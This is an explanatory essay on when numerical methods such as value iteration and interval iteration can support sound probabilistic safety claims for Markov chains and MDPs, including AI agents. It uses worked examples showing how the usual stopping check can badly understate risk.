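# When numerical approximations can support trustworthy probabilistic safety claims

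## Probabilistic safety claims and how their numbers are computed

A probabilistic safety claim states that the chance of some failure is below a given limit. Engineers make such claims about systems whose behaviour is partly random, for example because sensors are noisy, hardware wears out or a network protocol uses random choices to resolve conflicts. Researchers have recently started to make them about AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Such a claim might state that the chance of an agent ever reaching a failure state is below 1 in 1,000.

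To determine whether a probabilistic safety claim is true, somebody has to define which situations count as failures and specify a mathematical model that gives their probabilities. For an agent that handles customer records, failures might be all the situations in which personal data has leaked or the agent has overspent its budget. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agent behaviour, labels an agent's states in this way.

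### States, choices and the worst case

The simplest suitable model is a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The next move depends only on the current state, so the state must include any history that matters, such as a record of earlier tool calls. A state's reachability probability is the chance that a run starting there ever enters a given set of states. For a safety claim, that set is the failure states.

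Many systems also contain choices that cannot be assigned probabilities. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds such choices to a Markov chain. Each state s offers one or more actions, and each action a has its own probabilities P(s, a, s′) of leading to a next state s′. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain with one reachability probability per state. The maximal reachability probability is the largest value that any policy can produce, and the minimal one is the smallest. Policies could also use the whole history or pick actions at random, but this does not change the maximum, because some policy that uses only the current state always attains it (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024, *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*).

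A made-up agent with four states shows why the distinction matters. The agent starts in *work*, and every run ends in *done* or *failure*. In *work* it has two actions, *direct* and *staged*. *Direct* leads to *failure* with probability 0.0007 and otherwise to *done*. *Staged* leads to *fault* with probability 0.012 and otherwise to *done*. In *fault* the agent can only attempt recovery, which leads to *failure* with probability 0.05, leads to *done* with probability 0.45, and leaves the agent in *fault* with probability 0.5.

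Since every recovery eventually ends one way or the other, the risk from *fault* is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 0.1. A policy that chooses *staged* therefore has a risk of 0.012 × 0.1 = 0.0012, compared with 0.0007 for *direct*, so only the policy that chooses *direct* meets the claim of "below 1 in 1,000".

The right figure to quote depends on who makes the choice. *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) notes that choices in an MDP can represent control, concurrency (the unpredictable order in which parallel programs act) or an adversary. An operator who can force the agent to use *direct* may quote 0.0007. If the choice depends on a user's instructions or an attacker's message, the only figure that covers every case is the maximum, 0.0012. *PrIC3* (2020), a paper on automatic checking of MDPs, states the safety problem this way, as proving that the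 maximum probability of reaching a bad state is at most a threshold λ. The claim can also be stated positively, because the minimum probability of staying safe forever is one minus the maximum probability of failure.

When the agent's behaviour is fixed and can be inspected, no maximum is needed. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses a language model as the policy. The software turns each state into a text prompt, reads an action from the reply, and adds only the states that action can lead to, which produces a formal model called a Markov chain. Storm, a probabilistic model checker, computes probabilities from this model and can determine, for example, whether the chance of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1. The result applies only to a memoryless agent using one language model with fixed random seeds, one way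 of writing the prompts, and one modelled environment. Rewording the prompt may produce a different Markov chain with a different risk.

### The Bellman equation and three steps by hand

Write x(s) for the maximal probability of ever reaching failure from state s. In a failure state, x(s) = 1. In every other state the Bellman equation holds:

x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The risk in a state is the average risk one step later, under the worst available action. The Bellman operator takes a list of values, one for each state, and recomputes each value using the right-hand side of the equation. It leaves the true risks unchanged, so they are a fixed point of the operator.

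Other lists can also be fixed points. In the example, *done* leads only to itself, so its equation is x(*done*) = x(*done*), which any number satisfies. The true risks are the smallest solution, which assigns 0 to *done*. In general, such ambiguity comes from end components, which are sets of states that some policy can stay in forever. The state *done* is the most harmless kind of end component, and tools find it with a simple graph analysis, but larger ones are harder to handle.

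Value iteration finds the smallest solution by starting with 1 for failure states and 0 for all others, then applying the Bellman operator repeatedly until a stopping criterion is met. The first three steps for the four-state agent appear below.

| Step | *fault* | *work*, by *direct* | *work*, by *staged* | *work*, the larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0007 | 0.012 × 0 = 0 | 0.0007 |
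| 2 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075 | 0.0007 | 0.012 × 0.05 = 0.0006 | 0.0007 |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.075 = 0.0875 | 0.0007 | 0.012 × 0.075 = 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| True value | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

For the first two steps, *direct* looks more dangerous than *staged*, because the risk of *staged* takes time to appear. The order reverses at step 3. The remaining error under *staged* then halves with every step. The value for *work* is 0.00105 after four steps and about 0.0011977 after ten.

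Haddad and Monmege (2016) prove in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* that the value after n iterations equals the maximal probability of reaching the target within n steps. So 0.0009 is the exact risk of a failure within three steps. A claim about failure within a fixed number of steps needs only that many iterations. For a claim about whether a failure ever happens, the iteration reaches the answer only in the limit.

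In operations research and reinforcement learning, analysts usually apply a discount factor, which gives later events less weight and provides a simple rule for when to stop computing. Discounting would make little sense for the probability that a system ever fails, since a leak in the tenth year counts as much as one in the first hour.

### Why tools iterate instead of solving exactly

Linear programming can solve the Bellman equation exactly in polynomial time by expressing it as a set of linear inequalities with a quantity to minimise. Brázdil and colleagues report that, in practice, linear programming often performs worse than other methods on systems with more than a few thousand states, whereas value iteration can handle up to a few million.

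*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares many algorithms on 80 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. Standard value iteration in Storm gave 74 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and failed to answer 1 problem. Among methods that compute with exact fractions, a variant of value iteration called rational search solved 25 problems, the linear-programming solver SoPlex solved 10 in its exact mode, and the solver Z3 solved 1. Exact arithmetic did better inside policy iteration, a method that evaluates one policy at a time and then improves it. This solved 50 problems when the model was split into parts. Exact solving is therefore practical for a fair share of mid-sized models, but it still leaves many problems unsolved, and tools default to value iteration, which is faster.

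### Five places where the number can part from the truth

Some numerical error comes from the algorithm itself, which can stop too early. Volk, Heck and colleagues show a mild case in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial built around Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Their model has about 22,500 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.6314. When they loosen Storm's precision setting from its default of one in a million to 0.1, the tool returns 0.5815. A tight setting does not always prevent this error, because the usual rule stops the algorithm when the latest step changed no value by more than a tolerance, and the values can still be far from the answer at that point.

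Rounding errors arise because ordinary processors use floating-point arithmetic, a fixed-precision number format that rounds most results; even the decimal 0.1 has no exact binary form. Each error is tiny, but Hartmanns and colleagues warn that the final discrepancy can be arbitrarily large. In models that converge very slowly, an update can become too small for the format to register, and the values then stop changing before they reach the correct result. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) lists bugs and faulty third-party libraries as further sources of error, alongside rounding and unsound algorithms. It proposes certificates, which are data that let a simpler, independent program check the result.

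Both kinds of error occur even when the model is perfect. Finite sampling introduces error earlier, when the transition probabilities are unknown and must be estimated from observed runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for AI agents that builds a Markov chain from records of past runs, estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold. In its example of a household robot, 31 of 184 recorded transitions from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", which gives an estimated probability of 16.85 per cent. If those 184 observations are independent, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 12 to 23 per cent. Rare events are even harder to estimate. A transition that never occurred in the records would get probability zero, so the method adds a small constant to every transition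 that the designers consider possible. The estimated probability of an unseen transition then depends partly on the size of that constant.

More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct parameters that are wrong because conditions have changed or an expert guessed badly. Such errors can matter a lot. For Orchard, Volk and colleagues replaced each die probability of 1/6 with the range from 5/36 to 7/36 and computed the best and worst cases. The winning probability widened from 0.6314 to a range of 0.4315 to 0.7961, a larger effect than the player's choice of strategy has. In the four-state agent, correcting the probability of entering *fault* from 0.012 to 0.009 would lower the maximal risk from 0.0012 to 0.0009 and reverse the verdict on the claim.

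Errors are hardest to see when they come from something the model leaves out. *ProbGuard* describes each situation by a list of yes-or-no facts that domain experts select, such as whether the stove is on. Situations with the same answers count as the same state, even if they differ in other ways. If no fact on the list records whether a pan contains hot oil, the computed risk is an average over pans with and without it. The calculation also omits any failure that the experts did not label as one, and changing the precision setting does not correct this.

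Omissions can also make a system look less safe than it is. Volk and colleagues studied a version of Orchard in which somebody steals fruit at random before the game begins. A player wins with probability 0.6657 if they can see the trees and 0.6599 if they cannot. If winning counted as a failure, a model that ignored the player's limited view would overstate the maximal risk, which is the tolerable direction of error for a safety claim.

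### Why the direction of the error matters

Let p be the true maximal risk and λ the limit. To establish that p ≤ λ, one needs a guaranteed upper bound U ≥ p and a check that U ≤ λ. A lower bound L ≤ p cannot establish the claim, however close it is to p. It can only refute the claim, if L > λ.

Value iteration from zero produces lower bounds, so stopping early underestimates the risk. On the four-state agent, someone who stops after three steps gets 0.0009, which is under the limit of 0.001, and approves a system whose risk is 0.0012. One more step gives 0.00105, which is enough to disprove the claim that the risk is within the limit. Underestimates are harmless when the claim is that the probability of success is at least some value. The figure of 0.5815 for Orchard is far too low, but it still correctly supports the claim that good players win at least half their games.

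According to Brázdil and colleagues, standard value iteration in the popular model checkers gave only lower bounds until about a decade ago, with no sound rule for stopping. A method is sound when its stated error bound is guaranteed to hold. Interval iteration adds a decreasing sequence of upper bounds, so the true value always lies between the two sequences.

Tests on a sample of policies have the same asymmetry. Several statistical tools handle an MDP's choices by sampling policies and estimating the risk of each from simulated runs. Because a policy outside the sample may be riskier, the highest risk they find is at best a statistical estimate of a lower bound on the maximum. An upper bound must also account for the policies that were not sampled.

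## Proofs that the usual convergence check can fail

Value iteration from below never overstates a risk, but stopping it early can understate the risk, so users need to know by how much. Most tools use the last-change check, which stops the iteration once no value changes by more than a tolerance ε, and do not compute the remaining error. In 2017 Baier and colleagues listed the model checkers PRISM, MRMC and IscasMC among the tools that used this check, along with the MDP Toolbox, a general package for solving MDPs. A short proof shows that the check guarantees a bound on the error when the problem has a discount factor, but the proof fails for reachability probabilities, and very small counterexamples show that no other proof can work.

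### Why the check works with a discount factor

A discounted problem multiplies the value of the next state by a factor γ below 1. This makes the Bellman operator a contraction, meaning that if two lists of values differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after the operator is applied to both. The operator averages old values and takes the maximum over actions, neither of which can increase the largest difference, and the discount multiplies that difference by γ.

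Write T for the operator, x* for the true values, x_k for the values after k steps, and ‖u − v‖ for the largest difference between two lists in any state. Since x* = Tx* and x_k = Tx_{k−1},

‖x* − x_k‖ ≤ γ‖x* − x_{k−1}‖ ≤ γ(‖x* − x_k‖ + ‖x_k − x_{k−1}‖)

The first inequality is the contraction property. The second holds because the direct distance from x* to x_{k−1} is at most the length of the detour through x_k. Moving the error terms to the left gives (1 − γ)‖x* − x_k‖ ≤ γ‖x_k − x_{k−1}‖. So if the last change was at most ε,

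‖x* − x_k‖ ≤ γε / (1 − γ)

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a nearly identical bound for the values one step earlier. Their error is at most the last change divided by 1 − γ. He also bounds the number of steps the test needs to succeed. With γ = 0.99, a first change of 1 and a desired error of 0.001, that number is at most 1,152.

Even here, the error can exceed the tolerance. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a last change of 0.001 allows an error of up to 0.099. At γ = 0.999 the factor is 999. Decisions based on the values can be further off than the values. Grand-Clément shows that if the values have an error of at most e, a policy that picks the best-looking action in every state may fall short of the optimum by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 198e at γ = 0.99.

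The check is safer when the iterations themselves bound the true values. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) treats a discounted control problem with one iteration that always stays below the true values and another that always stays above them. The size of the last change only determines when to stop, so a tolerance that is too loose produces wide bounds but cannot make them false.

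Reachability has no discount, so γ = 1. The inequality (1 − γ)‖x* − x_k‖ ≤ γε then becomes 0 ≤ ε, which is true however large the error is.

### A counterexample with one undecided state

Suppose a system in the state *running* stays there with probability 1 − δ at each step, fails with probability δ/2, and ends safely with probability δ/2. Failing and ending safely are equally likely, so the risk of ever failing is 0.5. Starting from 0, value iteration gives after k steps

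x_k = ½(1 − (1 − δ)^k)

Let δ = ε = 10⁻⁶. The first step raises the value from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷. This change is below the tolerance, so the algorithm stops and reports a risk of one in two million. The true risk is one in two. Someone checking whether the risk is below 1 in 1,000 would approve the system and believe it had a 2,000-fold safety margin.

Since x_k is the probability of failing within k steps, the last change is the probability of failing at exactly step k. The remaining error is the probability of failing at any later step. In a system that runs for a long time, the last change can be tiny while the remaining error is large.

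A second system fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ in its first step and otherwise ends safely at once. After one step of value iteration, its computed value is also 5 × 10⁻⁷, but this time it is correct. A stopping rule that uses only the values computed so far cannot distinguish the two systems at that point, so it needs some information about the model.

For the first system, that information is δ, the chance of leaving *running* at each step. The error after k steps equals the last change times (1 − δ)/δ, which is the discounted bound with 1 − δ in place of γ. An analyst who knew δ could stop when the last change fell to about 10⁻¹², after roughly 13 million steps, and have a result correct to one in a million. Although a small enough tolerance exists for each model, none works for all models, and the analyst does not know in advance whether a chosen tolerance is small enough for theirs.

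Many tools offer a relative version of the check, which compares the change with the current value and stops when the change is at most ε times that value. This prevents the worst early stops, because a small change to a tiny value is still a large relative change. It fails more gradually. Each step closes a share δ of the gap between the current value x and ½, so the relative check stops once δ(½ − x) ≤ εx, which happens when x reaches ½ · δ/(δ + ε). The following values result from a tolerance of 10⁻⁶:

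| δ | Reported risk, absolute check | Reported risk, relative check | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.4990 | 0.4995 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.4900 | 0.4950 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.4000 | 0.4545 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000005 | 0.2500 | 0.5 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00000005 | 0.0455 | 0.5 |

Even in the top row, the absolute check leaves an error about a thousand times the tolerance. In the lower rows, both checks return numbers that are almost unrelated to the risk.

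Adding a discount factor γ just below 1 would make the proof work, and the iteration would converge with a guaranteed error bound, but to a different quantity, in which later failures count for less. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about 0.00005. Even γ = 0.999999 gives only 0.25.

### Haddad and Monmege's chain

The usual convergence check can fail even when a model contains no very small probabilities. Haddad and Monmege (2014) show this in *Reachability in MDPs* with a Markov chain in which every move out of an undecided state has probability ½. A tool that looked for probabilities such as 10⁻⁶ and tightened its tolerance when it found them would therefore not prevent every such failure.

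The states form a line numbered from 0 to 2n. State 0 is the target, and a run ends when it reaches state 0 or state 2n. It starts in the middle, at state n, and moves to each neighbour with probability ½. From every other inner state, it either moves one place further outward or jumps back to the middle, each with probability ½. The two halves mirror each other, so the probability of reaching the target is 0.5.

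The shortest route from the middle to the target takes n outward moves in a row, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. Value iteration gives state 1 the value 1/2 in the first step, state 2 the value 1/4 in the second, and so on, with one state changing per step. At step n, the middle state changes from 0 to 1/2ⁿ. If ε is at least 1/2ⁿ, the check stops the algorithm there, before it has counted any run that turns back before reaching the target.

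Haddad and Monmege ran PRISM on this chain with n = 10, which gives 21 states, and ε = 10⁻³. With the absolute check PRISM reported 9.77 × 10⁻⁴, which is 1/2¹⁰. With the relative check it reported 0.198. In both cases it announced that the iteration had converged, and it gave no warning. (The paper has a slip here: it prints 10⁻³ as smaller than 1/2¹⁰, but 10⁻³ is slightly larger, and this is why the absolute check passes.)

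The relative check fails for the same reason as in the one-state example. After the first few dozen steps, each step closes a nearly constant share r of the gap between the middle state's value and 0.5. For n = 10, r is about 6.55 × 10⁻⁴, and replacing δ with r in the earlier formula gives ½ · r/(r + ε) = 0.198, the value PRISM reported. Baier and colleagues later tried a 41-state version, for which PRISM returned about 0.1943 and MRMC returned 0. For n = 20 and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, the formula also gives 0.1943.

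The number r appears nowhere in the model's description. It is small because a run needs many lucky moves in a row, and it roughly halves each time the line grows by one state at either end. A 41-state chain with only fair coin flips therefore behaves like a one-state system with δ below one in a million. Examining a single application of the Bellman operator would not reveal this either, because the contraction only shows over many applications. In one step, a run from state 5 can only reach other undecided states, so two lists of values that differ by 1 in every undecided state still differ by 1 in state 5 after the operator is applied.

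In principle, a tool could skip the check and run for a number of steps fixed in advance. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) notes that the number needed to guarantee accuracy for reachability is exponential, although convergence typically takes far fewer steps. Haddad and Monmege cite an earlier bound, published without a proof, under which d^(8M) iterations are enough to identify the exact answer, where d is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities and M is the number of transitions. Their own chain with n = 10 has d = 2 and M = 40, so the bound is 2³²⁰, or about 10⁹⁶ steps. They improve on this bound and propose interval iteration as the practical fix.

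The check can also fail for expected totals, such as the expected cost or running time until a task ends. Baier and colleagues showed this by adapting the chain so that the correct total is 1 from every state except the last. With a tolerance of 1/2ⁿ, the check stops the computation after n steps, when the error is still more than 3/8.

The same problem occurs in games. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) studies games in which two opponents, such as an attacker and a defender, choose their actions simultaneously. Value iteration from below also converges to the true value in these games, but that value can be irrational and unreachable in finitely many steps, and there is no practical bound on the error at any given step.

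These examples prove that the check gives no guarantee, but finding out how often it misleads people on models they care about requires measurement. In *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, Ashok, Chatterjee and colleagues (2017) used PRISM's last-change check with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ inside one of their methods and saw no wrong results on their test models.

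### A textbook rule for long-run averages

The same paper refutes a stopping rule that a textbook had conjectured for the long-run average reward, which is the average amount gained per step over an unlimited run. Engineers use this average to measure, for example, how often an event occurs or how long requests wait for an answer.

Value iteration for this problem computes t_n(s), the largest expected total reward over n steps from state s. The increment Δ_n(s) = t_n(s) − t_{n−1}(s) estimates the average reward. If every state can reach every other state under some policy, all states have the same best average, and value iteration can safely stop when the largest and smallest increments differ by less than ε, because every increment is then within ε of that average. In a general MDP, a run may get stuck in a part of the model with a low average while other parts have a high one. The increments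 then settle at different levels, so the difference between the largest and smallest may never fall below ε.

Martin Puterman conjectured a weaker condition for general MDPs in his 1994 textbook. Under this condition, iteration stops when the spread, which is the difference between the largest and smallest increments, has shrunk by less than ε since the previous step, however large the spread still is.

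Ashok and colleagues refuted this with a two-state example in which a reward α can be set to any size. The best totals are 0.9α and α after one step, and 1.8α and 2α after two, so the increments are 0.9α and α both times. The spread has not changed, so the rule stops for every positive ε. But the true average is α from both states, so the estimate for the first state is too low by 0.1α, an error that grows without limit as α grows. The same example refutes a rule that Ashok and colleagues had themselves conjectured, which stops when no single increment changes by more than ε.

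A simple model can produce these totals. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9α per step, the other gives α, and switching between them takes one step with no reward. Over two steps, staying in the first state yields 1.8α, while switching yields α. Switching only becomes strictly better over 11 steps, when it yields 10α against 9.9α. Until then the increments stay constant, so a rule that stops once they settle would stop too early. The valid rule would have continued for any ε below 0.1α, because it checks how far apart the two states' increments are, not whether they have stopped changing.

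### Control problems where a small last change is informative

Some undiscounted problems have enough structure to make the last change meaningful. In *Value iteration with stopping criterion*, Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues (2026) study systems that a controller steers towards a target at the lowest total cost, with or without a discount. Their algorithm stops when the last change is below a limit throughout a chosen region, and the user can vary this limit from state to state. They prove that it stops after finitely many steps, and they bound the distance from the optimal cost. Unlike the contraction bound, theirs stays finite at γ = 1. With a suitable limit, the resulting controller also steers the system to the target, or close to it.

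These guarantees depend on assumptions that an engineer can test before running the algorithm. The system must respond continuously to its inputs, and the costs must be regular enough for a best input to exist at each step. The cost of each step must have a lower bound that grows with the distance from the target, and the total cost from any starting point must have an upper bound that also grows with that distance. If future costs are discounted, the discount factor γ must be close enough to 1 for the controller to keep moving towards the target.

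Together, the two cost conditions explain why the check works. When value iteration starts from zero, a small last change means that one more step in the plan would add little cost. Steps far from the target have a high cost, so the system must be close to it by then. The total cost from nearby points is small, so little cost can remain.

In a worked example with two state variables and a discount factor of γ = 0.98, the cost of each step is at least σ, a measure of distance from the target, and the total cost is at most 14σ. The algorithm stops when the last change is no more than 0.001σ. This takes 12 iterations and leaves an error of at most about 0.0144σ, roughly 14 times the limit on the last change. The contraction bound only guarantees an error within 49 times that limit. With a constant limit of 0.001 over a bounded region, the algorithm takes 18 iterations.

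The comparable ratio is far worse in the one-state example, where each step in *running* adds a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the total risk is 0.5, a million times as much. A bound of this kind would therefore multiply the tolerance by about a million. Granzotto and colleagues' theorems do not cover that example, because they apply only to deterministic systems and assume that each iteration is exact. The authors leave random behaviour and computational errors to future work.

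## Proofs that upper and lower bounds give a valid stopping rule

Interval iteration adds the upper bound that the last-change check lacks. It runs value iteration a second time, starting from 1, and stops when the two results are close. Two groups found this rule independently in 2014: Haddad and Monmege, and Brázdil and colleagues in an earlier version of their work.

### Two sequences with the truth between them

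For a maximal risk and a tolerance ε, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every failure state the value 1, and every state from which no policy can reach failure the value 0. These values never change.
2. Make two lists for the remaining, undecided states. The lower list x₀ has 0 everywhere, and the upper list y₀ has 1 everywhere.
3. Apply the Bellman operator to both lists.
4. If the lists differ by at most ε in every state, stop and return both. Otherwise go back to step 3.

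On the four-state agent, whose true maximal risk is 0.0012, this gives:

| Step | *fault*, lower | *fault*, upper | *work*, lower | *work*, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0007 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.325 | 0.0007 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 0.0875 | 0.2125 | 0.0009 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.09375 | 0.15625 | 0.00105 | 0.00255 |
| 5 | 0.096875 | 0.128125 | 0.001125 | 0.001875 |

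Stopping after three steps now gives the interval from 0.0009 to 0.0039. This interval contains the limit of 0.001, so it neither proves nor refutes the claim and no longer justifies approving the system. After five steps, the upper bound proves the weaker claim that the risk is below 0.002.

The proof that the truth always lies between the lists needs only one property of the Bellman operator T, called monotonicity: if a list u is at most v in every state, then Tu is at most Tv in every state. This holds because T takes averages with non-negative weights and then a maximum, and raising an input can never lower either. The true risks x* are probabilities, so x₀ ≤ x* ≤ y₀. Applying T to all three lists preserves the order, and T leaves x* unchanged, so

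x₁ = Tx₀ ≤ x* ≤ Ty₀ = y₁

Repeating the argument gives x_k ≤ x* ≤ y_k for every k. Once x_k and y_k are within ε of each other, both are within ε of x*, and their midpoint is within ε/2 of it. The argument doesn't depend on how fast the iteration converges, but it assumes exact arithmetic, since a rounding error can push a bound past the true value.

Haddad and Monmege prove that y_k, in the upper list, is the maximal probability that the run has not ended safely within k steps. In a Markov chain, the gap between y_k and x_k, its counterpart in the lower list, is therefore the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps.

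For the one-state system, which leaves *running* with probability δ at each step and then fails half the time, the upper sequence is

y_k = ½(1 + (1 − δ)^k)

and the gap y_k − x_k is (1 − δ)^k. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the interval after one step, where the last-change check would stop, runs from 0.0000005 to 0.9999995, so almost nothing is known yet. The system that fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷ at once and otherwise ends safely has the same lower bound after one step, but its upper bound is already 5 × 10⁻⁷. The upper list distinguishes two systems that look identical from below.

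Reducing the gap between the bounds to 10⁻⁶ takes about 13.8 million steps. Stopping after a million steps gives an interval from 0.316 to 0.684, which is wide but still contains the true probability. A decision may need far less precision. The lower bound passes 0.001 after about 2,000 steps, which is enough to reject a claim that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

On the 21-state chain of fair coin flips, where both of PRISM's checks had failed, Haddad and Monmege's prototype ran for 10,548 steps and returned the interval [0.4995, 0.5005]. This step count is about what one would expect, since each step closes roughly 6.55 × 10⁻⁴ of the remaining gap between the bounds, and shrinking the gap a thousandfold therefore takes ln(1000) / 0.000655, or about 10,500 steps.

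If only the starting state matters, the algorithm can stop as soon as that state's upper and lower bounds agree. Haddad and Monmege give a family of chains in which the bounds for the starting state reach the required precision after n − 1 steps, while those for another state, which the run rarely visits, need on the order of n² steps.

### Loops that keep the upper bound from falling

The proof guarantees that the interval contains the true value, but not that the interval ever becomes small. In some MDPs, an end component prevents it from shrinking enough.

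In one example, an agent can pass a document back and forth between two states, *draft* and *review*, indefinitely. In *review* it can also publish, which leads to failure or to a safe end, each with probability 0.5. The maximal risk from both states is 0.5, and the lower list reaches this value in two steps. The upper list starts at 1 in both states and stays there. In *draft* the only action leads to *review*, so the new value is 1. In *review* the operator takes the larger of 0.5 for publishing and 1 for going back to *draft*, so the new value is also 1. The interval therefore remains [0.5, 1] however many steps are run.

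The upper list gives the maximal probability of not having ended safely within k steps, so it counts every undecided run as a possible failure. A policy that never publishes leaves every run undecided, so the upper list stays at 1 for every k, even though the policy never fails.

Every value from 0.5 to 1 solves the Bellman equation for the loop, and iteration from above converges to the largest solution instead of the smallest. Tools commonly fix the values of states whose risk is exactly 0 or 1 before iterating, but this does not help here because the risk in the loop is 0.5. Haddad and Monmege use the same kind of loop as their example and note that a published theorem got this point wrong.

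Their remedy is to merge each maximal end component, one not contained in any larger end component, into a single state before the iteration starts. A graph algorithm finds these components in polynomial time. It deletes every action that might leave the current set of states, splits what remains into parts in which every state can reach every other, and repeats this on each part until nothing changes. The merged state keeps only the actions that can leave the component. Any component other than failure itself that has no such actions becomes part of the safe end, with risk 0.

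Merging does not change the maximal risk. Inside an end component, some policy can get from any state to any other with certainty, so every state can reach the best exit and all have the same risk. In the example, *draft* and *review* become one state whose only action is to publish, and the upper list falls to 0.5 in the first step. Merging is simpler for minimal risks, because a policy can avoid failure by staying in the component forever, so every end component outside the failure states has risk 0.

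After the merge, the Bellman equation has only one solution. Suppose u and v both solve it, and let σ be a policy that picks the best action in every state according to u. Under σ, the difference u − v in a state is at most its average one step later, because σ's action may not be the best one according to v. Applying this n times shows that the difference is at most the average of u − v after n steps, to which only runs that are still undecided contribute. Without end components, every run is eventually decided, so this average tends to 0 and u cannot exceed v anywhere. Swapping u and v gives the reverse inequality, so u = v. The upper and lower lists therefore converge to the same values, and interval iteration stops for every positive ε.

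Haddad and Monmege's method needs the whole model in memory to merge end components, while Brázdil and colleagues merge them as they find them. Their algorithm simulates runs through the model, building each state when it first reaches it, and updates the bounds only along those runs. A state that no run has visited can keep the bounds 0 and 1, which are always valid. On some models, the interval for the starting state becomes narrow after the algorithm has built only a small fraction of the state space.

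### How long the bounds take to meet

Haddad and Monmege also prove a limit on the number of steps. It depends on the smallest positive transition probability η and on I, the number of layers into which the undecided states can be sorted by their distance from a decision. Layer 1 contains the states in which every action has some chance of ending the run in the next step, either safely or in failure. Layer 2 contains the remaining states in which every action has some chance of reaching layer 1 or ending the run in the next step, and so on.

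From any undecided state, under any policy, some path of at most I steps leads to an end, and its probability is at least η^I. The chance of still being undecided after I steps is therefore at most 1 − η^I, and after nI steps at most (1 − η^I)ⁿ. The gap between the bounds cannot be larger than this, so interval iteration stops after at most

I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉

steps. For the one-state system, I is 1 and η is δ/2, which gives 27.6 million steps for a precision of 10⁻⁶, twice the real number. For the 21-state chain, I is 10 and η is ½, which gives about 70,700 steps for a precision of 10⁻³, almost seven times the 10,548 that the prototype needed.

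For small η^I the limit is roughly I · ln(1/ε) / η^I steps. Tightening the precision from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles this number, but each further layer multiplies it by more than 1/η. Lengthening the coin-flip chain from 21 to 41 states raises the actual number of steps for a precision of 10⁻⁶ from about 21,000 to about 22 million. Interval iteration can therefore be impractical for a model in which failure requires a long series of unlikely events. The lower list converges just as slowly on such a model, so dropping the upper list would not give an accurate answer sooner, and it would make it impossible to tell that the answer was not yet accurate.

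Haddad and Monmege suggest using the formula to reduce computation. The tool computes only the lower list for the first n steps. It then obtains a valid upper list by adding (1 − η^I)^⌊n/I⌋ to the undecided values and capping them at 1, and continues with both lists. In good cases this nearly halves the computing time.

After enough steps, the interval is so narrow that it contains only one fraction that could be the answer, and rounding to that fraction gives the exact risk and an optimal policy. Haddad and Monmege show that 8N³⌈(1/η)^N log₂ d⌉ steps are enough, where N is the number of states and d is the largest denominator among the transition probabilities. For the 21-state chain, this is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ steps, compared with about 10⁹⁶ under the older bound, but it is still not a practical way to get exact answers.

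A limit based on η and I is calculated as if every route to a decision were as unlikely as the least likely one. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations*, refine the analysis with the spectral gap, a property of the whole transition matrix. In the coin-flip chain, each step closes a fraction 6.55 × 10⁻⁴ of the gap between the upper and lower bounds. This fraction is also a property of the whole matrix, and it predicts the number of steps almost exactly.

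### Expected costs have no natural ceiling

The upper values for a probability can start at 1, because a probability is never above 1. An expected cost, such as the expected number of steps until a task ends, can be arbitrarily large, so it has no such obvious starting value. If the upper values start below the true cost, the proof fails at its first step, and they may approach the true cost from below.

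Baier and colleagues compute a safe starting point for models in which every policy eventually reaches the goal. The expected total cost is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits multiplied by the cost per visit. For a fixed policy, the expected number of visits to a state t is

Pr(ever reaching t) / (1 − Pr(returning to t after leaving it))

They replace the numerator with 1 and look for an upper bound on the probability of return. Their simplest method uses the smallest transition probability and the number of states in the part of the model that contains t. A sharper method works backwards from the goal in layers, similar to those in the convergence bound, and computes a lower bound on each state's probability of not returning.

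The choice of method affects how close the starting value is to the true cost. In a line of ten states where each step costs 1 and leads either forward or back to the beginning, with probability ½ each, the true expected cost from the beginning is 2,046. The simple method gives a starting value of 10,240, and the layered method gives exactly 2,046. On realistic models the starting values are often much looser. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) describes them as very conservative in practice, so that the upper list needs many iterations to come near the true values.

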